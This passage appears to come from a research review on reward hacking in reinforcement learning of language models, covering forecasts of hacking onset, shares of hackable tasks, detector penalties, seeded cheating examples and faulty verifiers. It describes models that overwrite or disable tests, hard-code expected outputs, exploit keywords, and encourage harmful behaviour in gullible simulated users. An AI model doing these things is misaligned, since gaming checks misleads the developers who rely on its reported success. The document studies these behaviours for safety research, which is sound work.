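### Forecasting a larger model from a smaller one

In the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, all with the same recipe and the overwriting loophole. They then used it to forecast the median onset of hacking for each of the eight recipes for the 4-billion-parameter model. For comparison, they predicted each recipe's median onset from five of its real runs. The table gives the average error of both methods against the other five runs.

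| Recipe for Qwen3-4B | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random order, lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
| Random order, first shuffle | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Random order, second shuffle | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Most-hacked problems first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Most-hacked problems last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easiest problems first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 rollouts per problem | 19.3% | 40.3% |
| 64 rollouts per problem | 8.5% | 22.3% |
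| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

The zeros in the first row probably result from how the researchers record onset. If hacking did not take over before the end of training in either the real runs or the simulations, every onset would be recorded as the last step and every error would be zero. The forecast would still be correct, but it would not test the timing. Without this recipe, the averages are 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the five real runs.

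A simulator fitted to a smaller model can forecast the median more accurately than five real runs of the recipe because five runs give a noisy estimate. When ten runs are split into two fives, the median of all ten always lies between the two medians. A forecast equal to that overall median would therefore have about half the error of the five-run forecast, or roughly 12%. SimHack's error is about the same, so its forecasts were about as accurate as a test with ten runs per recipe could show.

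The error alone does not show that SimHack can tell recipes apart. If most recipes had similar onsets, a developer might do fairly well by guessing the same step for all of them, and Deng and colleagues do not report how well that guess would do. The ranking is better evidence, because a constant guess cannot rank recipes. The correlation between the predicted and observed order was 0.85 for SimHack and 0.67 for the five real runs, where 1 means perfect agreement.

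A cautious developer would care less about the median than about the step by which only a fifth of runs have reached onset. SimHack was barely better than the real runs at predicting this step. On a score that penalises forecasts that are too late four times as heavily as those that are too early, SimHack's average penalty was 7.9%, against 8.3% for the real runs. With 32 rollouts per problem, SimHack did much worse, with a penalty of 14.4% against 3.8% for the real runs. It is therefore more useful for comparing recipes than for choosing a safe point to stop.

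The saving in compute depends on how many recipes the developer wants to compare. The ten reference runs took about 133 processor-hours in total, less than three runs of the larger model, which averaged about 49 each. But to estimate the starting probabilities, the researchers also sampled 1,024 answers to each of the 992 problems. That is just over a million answers, about as many as the larger model produces in 20 training runs of average length with the default settings. Sampling takes less compute than training on the same answers, and one set of samples serves every recipe with the same starting model, but the sampling still adds substantially to the 133 hours.

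### Rollouts, learning rate and problem order

Hacking set in earlier when the model made more attempts at each problem. If the model hacks in 1% of its rollouts on a problem, a group of 16 rollouts has a 15% chance of containing at least one hack, and a group of 64 has a 47% chance. Larger groups also give the model more rewarded hacks per step, which would explain the earlier onset under Lyu and colleagues' exposure measure.

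However, Deng and colleagues count onset in steps, and a step with 64 rollouts per problem contains four times as many rollouts as one with 16. If onset with 64 takes more than a quarter as many steps as with 16, the model has produced more rollouts by then. A developer limited to a fixed number of rollouts would need to compare onset in rollouts before concluding that small groups are safer.

The runs used a default learning rate of 0.00007 and lower rates of 0.00003 and 0.00001. Lower rates make each update smaller, which should delay hacking but also slows honest learning. To show that a lower rate helps, researchers would have to compare how much the models had learned by the time they started to hack.

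Problem order is a more promising setting to change because it does not require a different number of rollouts or smaller updates. Deng and colleagues trained the model with eight orders. Four were standard: random, easiest problems first, and two that put the problems the untrained model hacked most often either first or last. They used SimHack's forecasts to choose the other four from a larger set of orders designed by hand to delay hacking. The correlation between simulated and real onsets was 0.79. Hacking began 96.6% later on average with the four chosen orders than with the standard ones, or after nearly twice as many steps.

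This is a large delay, and the researchers confirmed it with real training runs. It is less clear how much the simulator contributed. The researchers designed all the candidates to delay hacking, so even a random choice among them might have done better than the standard orders. Training with some of the candidates that SimHack ranked poorly would have shown how much of the delay came from its forecasts and how much from the designs.

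The chosen orders also raised the share of correct, honest answers before onset by a relative 4.7%, for example from 20% to about 21%. Some of this gain may come from the extra training before hacking took over. Even so, the gain suggests that the chosen orders did not delay hacking by preventing the model from learning.

### Problems that spread hacking

Deng and colleagues also used the fitted numbers to rank the problems in the visible-examples environment by how much a rewarded hack on each one raises the simulated probability of hacking on the others. One of the top-ranked problems is to count the ways to colour a grid. The model's program returned 3, 6 and 580986 for the three grid sizes in the prompt and 0 for every other size.

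Hard-coded programs were rare at first, and a program that passed only the visible examples was usually an ordinary wrong solution. Yet hard-coding came to dominate the training runs, possibly because a rule such as "return the listed answers" works on almost any problem with visible examples, whereas a particular mistake in a grid-colouring method helps only with that problem. Counting suspicious answers before training would not reveal this difference.

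The ranking depends on patterns in the reference runs, so it does not prove that the top problems cause hacking elsewhere. A problem could also score highly because it happened to appear just before hacking spread. The direct test would be to remove the top problems, train again, and compare when hacking starts with when it starts after removing the same number of problems at random.

### What a forecast needs beforehand

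The results show that SimHack can forecast runs of a larger Qwen3 model after being fitted to runs of a smaller one, and can forecast other recipes after being fitted to one. Both models trained on the same problems with the same loophole. For the visible-examples loophole, the researchers refitted the simulator to five runs of the smaller model and forecast five of the larger. They did not use a simulator fitted to one loophole to forecast the other.

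New problems would be difficult for SimHack's current design because it learns a separate set of influences for each problem and has none for problems outside the reference runs. Deng and colleagues mention GPTfluence, a successor to Simfluence that can handle new examples, but they have not yet added such an extension to SimHack. They also used only Qwen3 models, and 4 billion parameters is far below the size of frontier models.

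The starting probabilities are also less reliable when the hack is rare. At the 0.09% baseline in Wong and colleagues' early runs, 1,024 samples per problem would contain about one hack on average, and many problems would have none. SimHack cannot compute the log-odds of a zero probability, so it replaces the zero with a small positive number. The forecast for those problems therefore starts from a number the researchers chose rather than measured.

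EleutherAI tried to estimate the rates of rare exploits by importance sampling, which oversamples the exploits and then corrects for this. Early in training, the estimates were still too low by orders of magnitude.

SimHack also needs a detector that can label hacks in the reference runs. A developer with such a detector could watch the real run and stop it when hacking begins to rise, but the forecast can help the developer choose a better recipe before paying for the run. The forecast does not protect against exploits that the detector misses or that only the larger model can find.

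### Forecasts without reference runs

A developer can also look for warning signs during the run. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems with three exploits available. At regular intervals, they showed the model a fixed set of cheating programs and asked whether each program solved the problem, whether it would pass the tests, and what would make it pass. Two judge models scored the replies, and the researchers tracked the share of programs for which the model scored highly on all three questions.

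This share reached 35% at about step 124, and hacking reached a sustained 25% at about step 164. The answers also helped predict later hacking better than the current hack rate did alone. Among checkpoints where the model hacked in under 5% of its rollouts, those with high scores on the questions had an average hack rate of 37% twenty steps later. Checkpoints with low scores where the model already hacked in 15% to 30% of rollouts averaged 25% after the same interval.

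The 40-step warning is less certain than these figures suggest. Beigi and colleagues call the 35% threshold descriptive, and it comes from the same runs in which they measured the warning. They would need to apply the same threshold to new runs to learn how often it gives a false alarm or misses hacking. The questions also require a set of known cheating programs, so this method has the same difficulty with unfamiliar exploits.

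One could also derive the update instead of fitting it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) shows that the Price equation from evolutionary biology also describes how reinforcement learning changes a model's behaviour. In biology, the equation relates the change in a trait's average to how strongly the trait goes along with having more offspring. In training, reward takes the place of offspring, so a behaviour spreads if it tends to occur in high-scoring answers, whether or not it helped to earn the score. The equation's estimates closely matched the changes measured in models trained with GRPO. But it describes the change from one generation to the next, so forecasting an onset 100 steps away would still require simulating the steps in between, and errors could accumulate.

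## How small a share of hackable episodes is enough

In almost every experiment so far, every training task had the loophole and every successful hack earned its full reward. A real training set probably mixes tasks with and without loopholes, and developers catch some of the hacks. A claim such as "1% is enough" could therefore refer to any of three quantities. The hackable share is the fraction of training tasks that have the loophole. The rewarded share is the fraction of successful hacks that a detector misses and that keep their reward. The seeded share is the fraction of cheating examples in the data used to fine-tune the model before reinforcement learning.

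If the model tries the hack equally often on all tasks, the quantities combine as follows:

rewarded hacks per step = rollouts per step × attempt rate × hackable share × paid share

Seeding raises the attempt rate, which is how often the model tries the hack at the start.

### What the arithmetic predicts for a mixed training set

Suppose a run uses 256 rollouts per step and has an attempt rate of 0.09%, as in the early test-overwriting runs. If every task is hackable, the model earns about 0.23 rewards for hacking per step, or about one every four steps. If a tenth of the tasks are hackable, it earns about 0.023 per step, or one every 43 steps. That is still between four and five rewarded hacks over 200 steps, so the model would almost certainly find the exploit. If only one task in a hundred is hackable, more than 60% of 200-step runs would end without a rewarded hack.

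Whether the hack then spreads depends on how much reward it loses on the sound tasks. Suppose that the hack replaces honest work, that the model cannot tell hackable tasks from sound ones, and that a successful hack and a correct answer both earn a reward of 1. Hacking every task earns an average reward equal to the hackable share, h, while working honestly earns the honest success rate, s, so hacking gains on average only if h is greater than s. For a model that solves 20% of its tasks honestly, hacking lowers the average reward if 10% of tasks are hackable and raises it if 30% are. The average-advantage formula for a fallible judge gives the same condition, because a hack that works on 30% of tasks succeeds as often as one that a judge accepts 30% of the time.

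Before training, Qwen3-4B solved about 20% of the standard coding problems that Wong and colleagues used and 49% of their easy set. By this rule, about a fifth of the standard problems and half of the easy ones would need the loophole before hacking brought more reward than honest solving. In the experiment, every problem had the loophole, but hacking still took over in fewer runs on the easy set than on the standard set, and about 70 steps later.

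The threshold is lower when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the model never solves half of its tasks and solves 40% of its attempts at the other half, so that s is 20% overall. On a task the model never solves, a failed hack has an advantage of zero because every other rollout fails too. A successful hack is the only success in its group and, with 16 rollouts, has an advantage of +3.9. On the easier tasks, a successful hack has an advantage of +1.2 and a failed one −0.8. Across both halves, the average advantage of hacking is zero when about 14% of episodes are hackable. The threshold also moves during training, since the honest success rate rises as the model learns and falls if hacking displaces honest work.

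Other assumptions remove the threshold altogether.

| The hack and the tasks | Hackable share at which hacking gains on average |
|---|---|
| The hack replaces honest work, and the model cannot recognise the loophole | Above the honest success rate |
| The model can add the hack to an honest answer at no cost | Any share above zero |
| The model can add the hack, which costs c on every task and earns b on hackable ones | Above c/b |
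| The hack replaces honest work, but the model can recognise the loophole | Any share above zero, on the hackable tasks only |

For example, if including a keyword lowers the reward by 0.07 on every task and adds 0.3 on the hackable ones, more than 23% of tasks must be hackable for the keyword to raise the average reward.

A model that overwrites the tests gives up almost no reward on sound tasks. It can write its best solution and put an empty `run_tests` after it. The real tests run anyway there, so a correct solution still passes. The threshold would give little protection against this exploit, at least until the model stopped trying to solve the problems.

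When the loophole is recognisable, keeping the share of hackable tasks small mainly delays hacking. If only the hackable tasks reinforce the habit, and they make up a tenth of the training set, each step reinforces it roughly a tenth as much as if every task were hackable, so hacking should take about ten times as many steps to spread. A long enough run would still reach the same level of hacking.

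The share that matters is also specific to each exploit. A patch that handles only the file names in one test, like the one Rajan found for Django, is useless on other tasks, while a general habit such as returning the expected outputs could work on many. Two training sets with the same number of faulty tasks could therefore pose quite different risks.

### Experiments with mixed tasks

A short literature search found no coding experiment that trains models on different shares of hackable episodes and compares the results. Deng and colleagues did not vary this share in any of their 33 recipes. The closest thing to a direct sweep comes from an older experiment on chatbots.

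In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from users simulated by another language model. In one environment, the model acts as a therapist, and users talk to it about problems such as drinking, gambling or theft. Only "gameable" users give a good rating when the model encourages the harmful behaviour. The model receives a short profile of each user, and the profiles of gameable users suggest that they are gullible or depend too much on the chatbot. After each round, the researchers trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations with KTO, a method that needs only positive and negative examples.

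When only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model still encouraged harmful behaviour in them and gave the rest appropriate advice. The effect on gameable users showed little sign of weakening as their share fell.

A model that could not tell the users apart would have earned less reward by encouraging everyone, because 98% of them would have rated it badly. The profiles made the loophole recognisable, and when a model can recognise the loophole, any share of hackable episodes can be enough. The researchers trained until the reward stopped rising, so the flat curve shows the models' final behaviour but not how long they took to reach it. A smaller share might still have delayed the behaviour. The experiment used a different training method and reward from the coding experiments, so the 2% figure does not carry over to programming.

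Such selective behaviour is hard to see in an average. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored no differently from the original on general tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Similarly, if 2% of tasks are hackable and the model hacks on every one, its overall hack rate is only 2%, so it never reaches an onset defined as hacking in half of all rollouts. In a mixed set, researchers need to measure hacking on the hackable tasks separately.

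In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on the arithmetic game Countdown-Code with either all or half of the prompts hackable. They used ordinary GRPO as a baseline for their own method. In the half-hackable version, the sound prompts include a notice that changes to the test file or the given numbers will not affect the score. When every prompt was hackable, two of three ordinary GRPO runs collapsed, and the models became much worse than the starting model at solving problems in a version without the loophole. When half were hackable, ordinary GRPO produced about as much honest skill as training with the various countermeasures, because the model kept learning arithmetic from the sound half, whatever it did on the other half. Two shares are too few to show how the effect varies with the share of hackable prompts,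 and the result is better evidence about protecting honest skill than about preventing hacking.

Ward and colleagues also trained SmolLM2-135M, a very small model, on six toy tasks in which half of the prompts are hackable. In one task, the model answers questions about everyday objects. A correct answer earns 1, and on questions about colour, words such as "actually" earn an extra 0.1 each. "A banana is actually yellow" therefore scores 1.1, so the model can hack the reward while still answering correctly. Plain training led the model to use such words often. But because the researchers had adjusted the tasks until plain training produced hacking, the results cannot show how often making half of the prompts hackable is enough to produce it.

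The most useful of the six is a sorting task in which copying the list unsorted earns reward on the hackable prompts, because a response that does this cannot also sort the list. The sound prompts normally specify an output format, which makes them easy to recognise. In a variant without the format instruction, the only cue was that the lists in the sound prompts began with their largest number. The model did not learn to use this cue, so it copied the list on every prompt and never learned to sort.

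The threshold rule can explain this. A copied list earns 0.7 to 1.0 on the hackable half and little on the other half, so it averages roughly 0.35 to 0.5. A model of this size probably sorted too poorly at first to match that average, and once it stopped sorting, it produced no good answers for training to reinforce.

### When only some hacks keep their reward

Developers can lower the share of episodes in which a hack earns reward by running a detector during training. They can subtract a penalty from the reward of each flagged answer or exclude the answer from the update. Wong and colleagues tried both methods in early runs in the test-overwriting environment, with three seeds per condition.

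The researchers began with perfect detection, using the real tests to identify every successful hack. They penalized each hack 3 points, leaving it only the 0.5 that any program earns for compiling. Models trained this way hacked about as rarely as the untrained model. When the researchers instead excluded every hack from the training updates, hacking still rose slowly to 0.9%.

This probably happened because the detector flagged only programs that failed the real tests. Correct programs that overrode `run_tests` stayed in training, kept their reward, and became more common. The model therefore kept learning to write its own `run_tests`, which produced a hack whenever it could not solve the problem. The penalty stopped this because it scored each such hack below the correct answers in its group, whereas a dropped hack gets no score. Even when no hacks are rewarded, a model may therefore still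 learn to hack if training rewards part of the exploit.

Under both methods, the models solved more test problems than the control did. This is an encouraging result for withholding reward from hacks, but the researchers could not explain the difference.

They then made the detector less accurate by flipping some of its verdicts at random. At 90% accuracy, 10% of hacks keep their full reward and 10% of honest answers lose 3 points by mistake. Wong and colleagues later compared the average rewards at this accuracy, assuming that an honest attempt succeeds 35% of the time, roughly the rate when hacking breaks out. The other rows below are only illustrations that use the same arithmetic.

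| Detector accuracy | Hacks that keep their reward | Average reward for hacking | Average reward for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.50 | 1.55 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 50% | 2.00 | 0.05 |

Hacking breaks even with honest work when 17.5% of hacks are rewarded, which is half the honest success rate of 35%. If the detector never flagged honest work, the break-even point would be 35%. The same condition applies to the share of hackable episodes, since both cases compare an exploit that works some of the time with honest work that also works some of the time.

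The later experiment repeated these conditions with ten seeds and found less hacking with more accurate detectors, consistent with the table. The pattern was less clear in the early runs. With 90% accuracy and a penalty, one of the three runs learned to hack often, and the average hack rate across the three was 15%. No other early run with a penalty passed 20%, even though several had less accurate detectors. Most runs either hacked little or jumped to a hack rate between 40% and 60%, so an average over three runs depends heavily on chance.

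In the run where hacking broke out, the detector missed a few hacks at about step 50, and the average hack briefly earned more than the average answer. By about step 100, a fifth of the rollouts were hacks, and they earned 0.8 on average, as predicted. An honest attempt earns more than that on average across all problems, but a wrong answer that escapes a penalty earns only 0.5. GRPO compares answers to the same problem, so hacking was still the better choice on problems the model could not solve.

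A penalty of 4 would have lowered the average reward for hacking to −0.1. It would also have reduced the reward more for each honest answer that the detector flagged by mistake.

Dropping flagged answers works differently because it leaves the average reward for a hack unchanged. Each hack left in the batch still earns 3.5 points, and the dropped hacks give the model no negative signal. With a detector that catches 90% of hacks, the expected number of rewarded hacks falls from 0.23 to 0.023 per step, the same drop as when a tenth of the tasks were hackable. This delays hacking without removing the incentive to hack. Across all the detectors in the early set, hacking passed 20% in four runs that dropped flagged answers and in one that penalised them.

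Khalifa and colleagues varied the reward for hacking in another way. In Countdown-Code, they caught every hack but subtracted only 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from its reward of 1. The model was a version of Qwen2.5-7B that hacked almost all the time without a penalty. On average, giving every hack a reward of 0.75 is the same as giving three quarters of them the full reward. All three penalties kept hacking below 20%, larger ones worked better, and honest success continued to improve. It is surprising that the smallest penalty was enough, because a hack still gets more reward than an honest attempt gets on average on any problem the model solves less than 75% of the time. The penalty only ensures that a correct answer always gets more reward than a hack in the same group, which may have allowed honest solutions to spread.

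All of the degraded detectors in this section made mistakes at random. A real detector is more likely to miss the same kind of hack every time, so close to 100% of hacks of that kind would be rewarded, whatever the average across all hacks.

### Cheating examples before reinforcement learning

The claim that 1% is enough comes from Countdown-Code, where the 1% is the seeded share. During reinforcement learning, every task in the game had the loophole and every hack was rewarded.

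The prompt in this game says the model earns reward only if the test passes and the format is right. The model can solve the problem, change the problem, or disable the check.

Developers often prepare a model for reinforcement learning by fine-tuning it on solutions from a stronger model, which is called distillation. Khalifa and colleagues collected 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, with summaries of its reasoning. Without being asked to cheat, o4-mini sometimes rewrote the checking function or made it return true when it could not find a solution. The researchers then kept only the solutions that passed the test, a common practice. About 1.2% of the remaining 15,599 solutions, or roughly 190, were cheats.

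The filter removed honest failures but could not remove cheats, because a cheat is designed to pass the test. On problems o4-mini could not solve, the remaining examples were therefore cheats, and the smaller models may have learned from them to cheat specifically when they could not solve a problem.

The study used eight Llama and Qwen models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters. With reinforcement learning alone, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack. The researchers fine-tuned the others on the 15,599 examples for five passes, and then trained them with GRPO on new problems. The fine-tuned models hardly hacked at first, but hacking began to spread in the susceptible ones within about 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached hacking rates of 80% to 90% during training. In the final test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked on 96.3% of problems when it always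 chose its most likely next token, and on 85.0% with ordinary random sampling.

Honest success fell as hacking rose in these two models. The seeding worked on only some models. Hacking stayed near zero in Llama-3.1-8B and below 20% in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B.

In the control run described earlier, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hardly hacked after fine-tuning without the cheating examples. This links the hacking to those examples rather than to fine-tuning itself or the loophole alone. That model also solved about 78% of problems honestly, the best result of any condition the researchers tried.

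The form of the hack also fits this explanation. Nearly all of the seeded model's hacks disabled the check, as o4-mini's had. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack without examples, instead always changed the target to a number it could reach. These are different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Ward and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning on Qwen3-8B with the same data and settings. Before reinforcement learning, the model hacked at a rate of 4.7%, about four times the 1.2% share of cheats in the data. This may be because a weaker model gets stuck more often than o4-mini did. The seeded share may therefore understate its effect on the model. Lyu and colleagues, who planted empty answers to fool judge models, likewise found that the important factor was how often the model produced the exploit when training began.

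### Whether the share or the number of examples matters

Some of the smaller models might have resisted only because they had seen too few cheats. To test this, Khalifa and colleagues made sets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats and the rest were honest solutions. They fine-tuned three 3-billion-parameter models on each set before the usual reinforcement learning.

| Model | Hack rate with 5% cheats | Hack rate with 10% or 20% cheats |
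|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | About 80% | About 80% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | About 19% | About 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | About 40% | About 45–52% |

All three models started hacking latest when only 5% of episodes were hackable. The share of hackable episodes affected only the timing for Llama, but the two Qwen models also ended up hacking less at 5%. Results differed little between 10% and 20%, so the effect seems to level off.

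The researchers' sweep cannot separate the effect of the share of cheats from the effect of their number. They fixed the total at 2,000 and used doses of 100, 200 and 400 cheats, so the number rose along with the share. They nevertheless conclude that the share matters, and contrast this with work on data poisoning in which a roughly constant number of examples was enough whatever the size of the dataset.

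In the main experiment, Llama-3.2-3B saw about 190 cheats among more than 15,000 honest solutions and hacked less than 20% of the time. In the sweep, it saw only 100 cheats among 1,900 honest solutions and hacked about 80% of the time. The model hacked more after seeing fewer cheats, which gives the researchers' view some support. But the main experiment also gave it eight times as many honest solutions to learn from, and a model that solves more problems has less to gain from hacking. A cleaner test would keep the honest examples fixed and vary only the number of cheats.

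Honest examples may even have reduced hacking in Qwen2.5-3B. The model hacked on about 60% of problems after reinforcement learning alone, but on about 19% when it had first trained on the set with 5% cheats.

Seeding can also make up for a small hackable share. At the 4.7% rate that Ward and colleagues measured, 256 rollouts would contain about 12 hacks. If a tenth of the tasks were hackable, about 1.2 of those hacks would be rewarded at each step. That is five times as many as an unseeded model with a 0.09% attempt rate would produce if every task had the loophole.

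## When the verifier is wrong by accident

Researchers planted most of the loopholes described so far, but ordinary verifiers also make unintended mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies and finds that programs that compare a mathematical answer with a stored one mostly err by rejecting right answers, for example by failing to match 1/2 with 0.5. Unit tests and judge models mostly err by accepting wrong answers. One mathematics checker in the survey accepts an answer that is off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or more.

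Ray also wrote a faulty checker for tool calls, the structured commands a model uses to operate other software. It checked only that the required fields were present, and accepted 87% of the incorrect calls that Ray generated, including some that named the wrong tool.

### How many tasks accept a wrong patch

The June 2026 version of Rajan's audit found that 14 of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified (28.5%) accepted an incorrect patch. (Another version reports 11.) Nine tasks accepted one from Claude Sonnet 4's first attempts, and five more did so over two further rounds, in which the model could learn from the logs of its failures. All 14 tasks come from two projects, Django and Astropy.

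Rajan also sampled 20 tasks from R2E-Gym, a larger collection of software repair tasks, and allowed one attempt at each. Only 16 gave a usable result, and four of those accepted an incorrect patch, hence the 25.0% figure. Because the samples are small, the 95% intervals are wide, at about 18% to 42% for SWE-bench Verified and about 10% to 50% for R2E-Gym.

In the published results of 134 model submissions, success rates were 14.1 percentage points higher on the flagged tasks than on other tasks that human developers had rated as equally difficult. Weak tests could explain this gap. But every submission attempted the same 14 flagged tasks, so their agreement is weak evidence that the gap would appear in another sample of tasks.

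Adding tests does not always help. Rajan had a language model write extra tests for 11 weak tasks, and 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result failed on the real fix. Training with those tests would have punished correct work.

### Random and systematic errors

An audit of this kind counts the tasks on which a wrong answer can pass, but the effect on training also depends on what triggers the error. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if it depends only on whether the answer is right, as when a verifier reverses one verdict in ten regardless of what the answer looks like. An error is systematic if it depends on some feature of the task or the answer, such as a keyword. A model can learn to write a keyword that triggers a systematic error, but it can't learn which wrong answers will pass when errors are random.

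Research on imperfect verifiers has produced two accounts that seem to conflict. One is that training tolerates a good deal of error. Suppose a verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, at random. Wrong answers then earn 0.2 on average and right ones 0.9. The difference is

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

or 0.7 in this case, where the false-negative rate is the share of right answers that the verifier rejects. Right answers still earn more, so training should move in the right direction, only more slowly. Gupta and Joshi describe an analysis that predicts slower learning when J is positive, none when it is zero and collapse when it is negative.

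The other explanation is that training amplifies small flaws into hacking. In Khalifa and colleagues' arithmetic game, about 190 cheating examples were enough to make some models hack in most of their rollouts, which supports this explanation.

### Noise that no answer can trigger

The tolerant account is well supported when the errors are random. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short Python problems with three tests each. With a set probability p, they reversed every test result for a whole group of rollouts, redrawing the errors each time the model returned to a problem. They always evaluated the trained model using the correct results.

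Reversing a whole group turns each reward r into 1 − r, which changes the sign of every advantage but not its size. If each group is reversed with probability p, the advantages are on average (1 − 2p) times their correct values. At 20% noise, 60% of the signal remains.

Without noise, the model's score on 90 validation problems rose from 0.487 to 0.890, where 1 means passing every test. With up to 20% noise, the final score was within one percentage point of that. It was 2.0 points lower at 30% noise and much lower at 40% or more. Each setting had only three to six runs, and the 95% interval for the effect of 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

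Noise did more damage when it affected rollouts separately than when it affected whole groups. Reversing the results of a random 10% of rollouts lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, and reversing 10% of individual test results lowered it to 0.854. Reversing 10% of whole groups lowered it only to 0.891. Groups where every rollout fails may partly explain the difference. Reversing the whole group gives every rollout full marks, and the model learns nothing from equal rewards. Reversing one rollout in a group of eight gives a wrong program an advantage of +2.65. When 10% of rollouts are reversed, 57% of these all-failing groups contain at least one reversed rollout.

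Tolerance for wrong rewards also varies between models. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72% on a mathematics benchmark after training with rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 76% without noise, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with rewards reversed on 30%.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether each program would pass. Unlike the artificial noise, this judge's mistakes could depend on what the program looked like. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked early at 0.704 and then declined, while the judge's rewards kept rising. The trained model may have been learning what the smaller judge wrongly accepts, but the researchers did only one run per judge and did not identify an exploit.

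### One word that earns full marks

Egashira and colleagues tested systematic errors directly by training Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They set the difficulty so that both models started at about 20% correct and reached about 90% when trained with a sound verifier. Each run lasted up to 500 steps, with four attempts at each of 64 new problems per step. The table gives the share of correct answers on fresh problems after training.

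| Error built into the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
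| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors reduced Qwen's performance only slightly but reduced OLMo's by up to 13.5 points, so "delay" understates their effect within 500 steps. Systematic rejection of right answers did little harm because the models learned to avoid whatever triggered it. When the verifier rejected everything in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo inserted repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misidentify the language.

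The two keywords had very different effects. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start of an otherwise normal solution. Once nearly every answer contained it, nearly all earned full reward and the models stopped improving. The effect of "python" was worse. Models that used the word also tended to write a program and invent its output, so rewarding the word made both more common. One such answer to the sum above was −33.0534, when the right answer is 79.637.

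To explain the difference, the researchers measured each phrase's conditional advantage, the average advantage that answers containing the phrase would have under a perfect verifier. It is positive if the phrase tends to appear in right answers. They then trained 51 models, each with a verifier that accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase.

| Phrase | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Correct answers after training |
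|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Common phrases that went with wrong answers caused collapse, and phrases that went with right answers caused a plateau. The result for "Let me verify" is surprising because the model stopped using the phrase, even though about 15 of the 256 rollouts per step would have contained it at first and all of those would have earned reward. The researchers' explanation is that a rarer phrase associated with wrong answers fades as the model learns to solve the problems in a style without it. Lyu and colleagues' exposure measure does not account for this competition between styles.

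The verifier's initial error rate was also a poor guide to how well the models would do. The models reached a plateau when the verifier accepted answers close to the right one on either side. They did worse when it accepted close answers on only one side, even though it then made fewer errors. Aiming at the right answer is the safest way to land inside a two-sided range, but the right answer is at the edge of a one-sided range, so the safest aim there is somewhat too high or too low.

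A less reliable exploit did less damage. When "python" earned reward only half the time, the models did not exploit it, which makes sense once honest attempts succeed more often than that. When it earned reward 80% of the time, it delayed training but no longer caused a complete collapse. The main results also held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, but the researchers chose the errors in every case.

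### The same wrong answer on many problems

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, add that the harm also depends on how many problems reward the same wrong answer.

The experiment uses a task small enough to calculate every probability exactly. A network with about 100,000 parameters multiplies two numbers from 2 to 9, which makes 64 problems, and answers with one of the 100 two-digit strings from 00 to 99. For each problem, the verifier accepts the right answer and one wrong answer. In some versions, the accepted wrong answer is different for every problem. In others, groups of problems share the same one, with the largest group containing all 64 problems. The false-positive rate is the same in every version, because the verifier accepts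 exactly one of the 99 wrong answers to each problem.

Before reinforcement learning, the network answered correctly 44% of the time. Averaged across problems, 12.8% of the probability it gave to answers that would earn reward was on the wrong answer. Li and colleagues call this share the hack fraction.

If training only filtered out the rejected answers, the hack fraction would not change. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and an accepted wrong answer 5% of the time. Both earn a reward of 1, so filtering multiplies both shares by the same factor, raising them to 89% and 11%. The model gives accepted wrong answers more often than before, but the ratio is still eight to one. Training with a penalty for moving away from the starting model would also preserve this ratio if it reached its optimum.

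Real training differs because all the problems use the same parameters. A problem that accepts the wrong answer "17" makes "17" more likely elsewhere too, and a problem that rejects it makes it less likely. Let V be the share of answers that the verifier currently accepts, and u the share of problems that accept "17". An accepted "17" is 1 − V above the average reward and a rejected one is V below it. If the model gives this answer equally often on every problem, and the problems influence one another equally, the net push on it is proportional to

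u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

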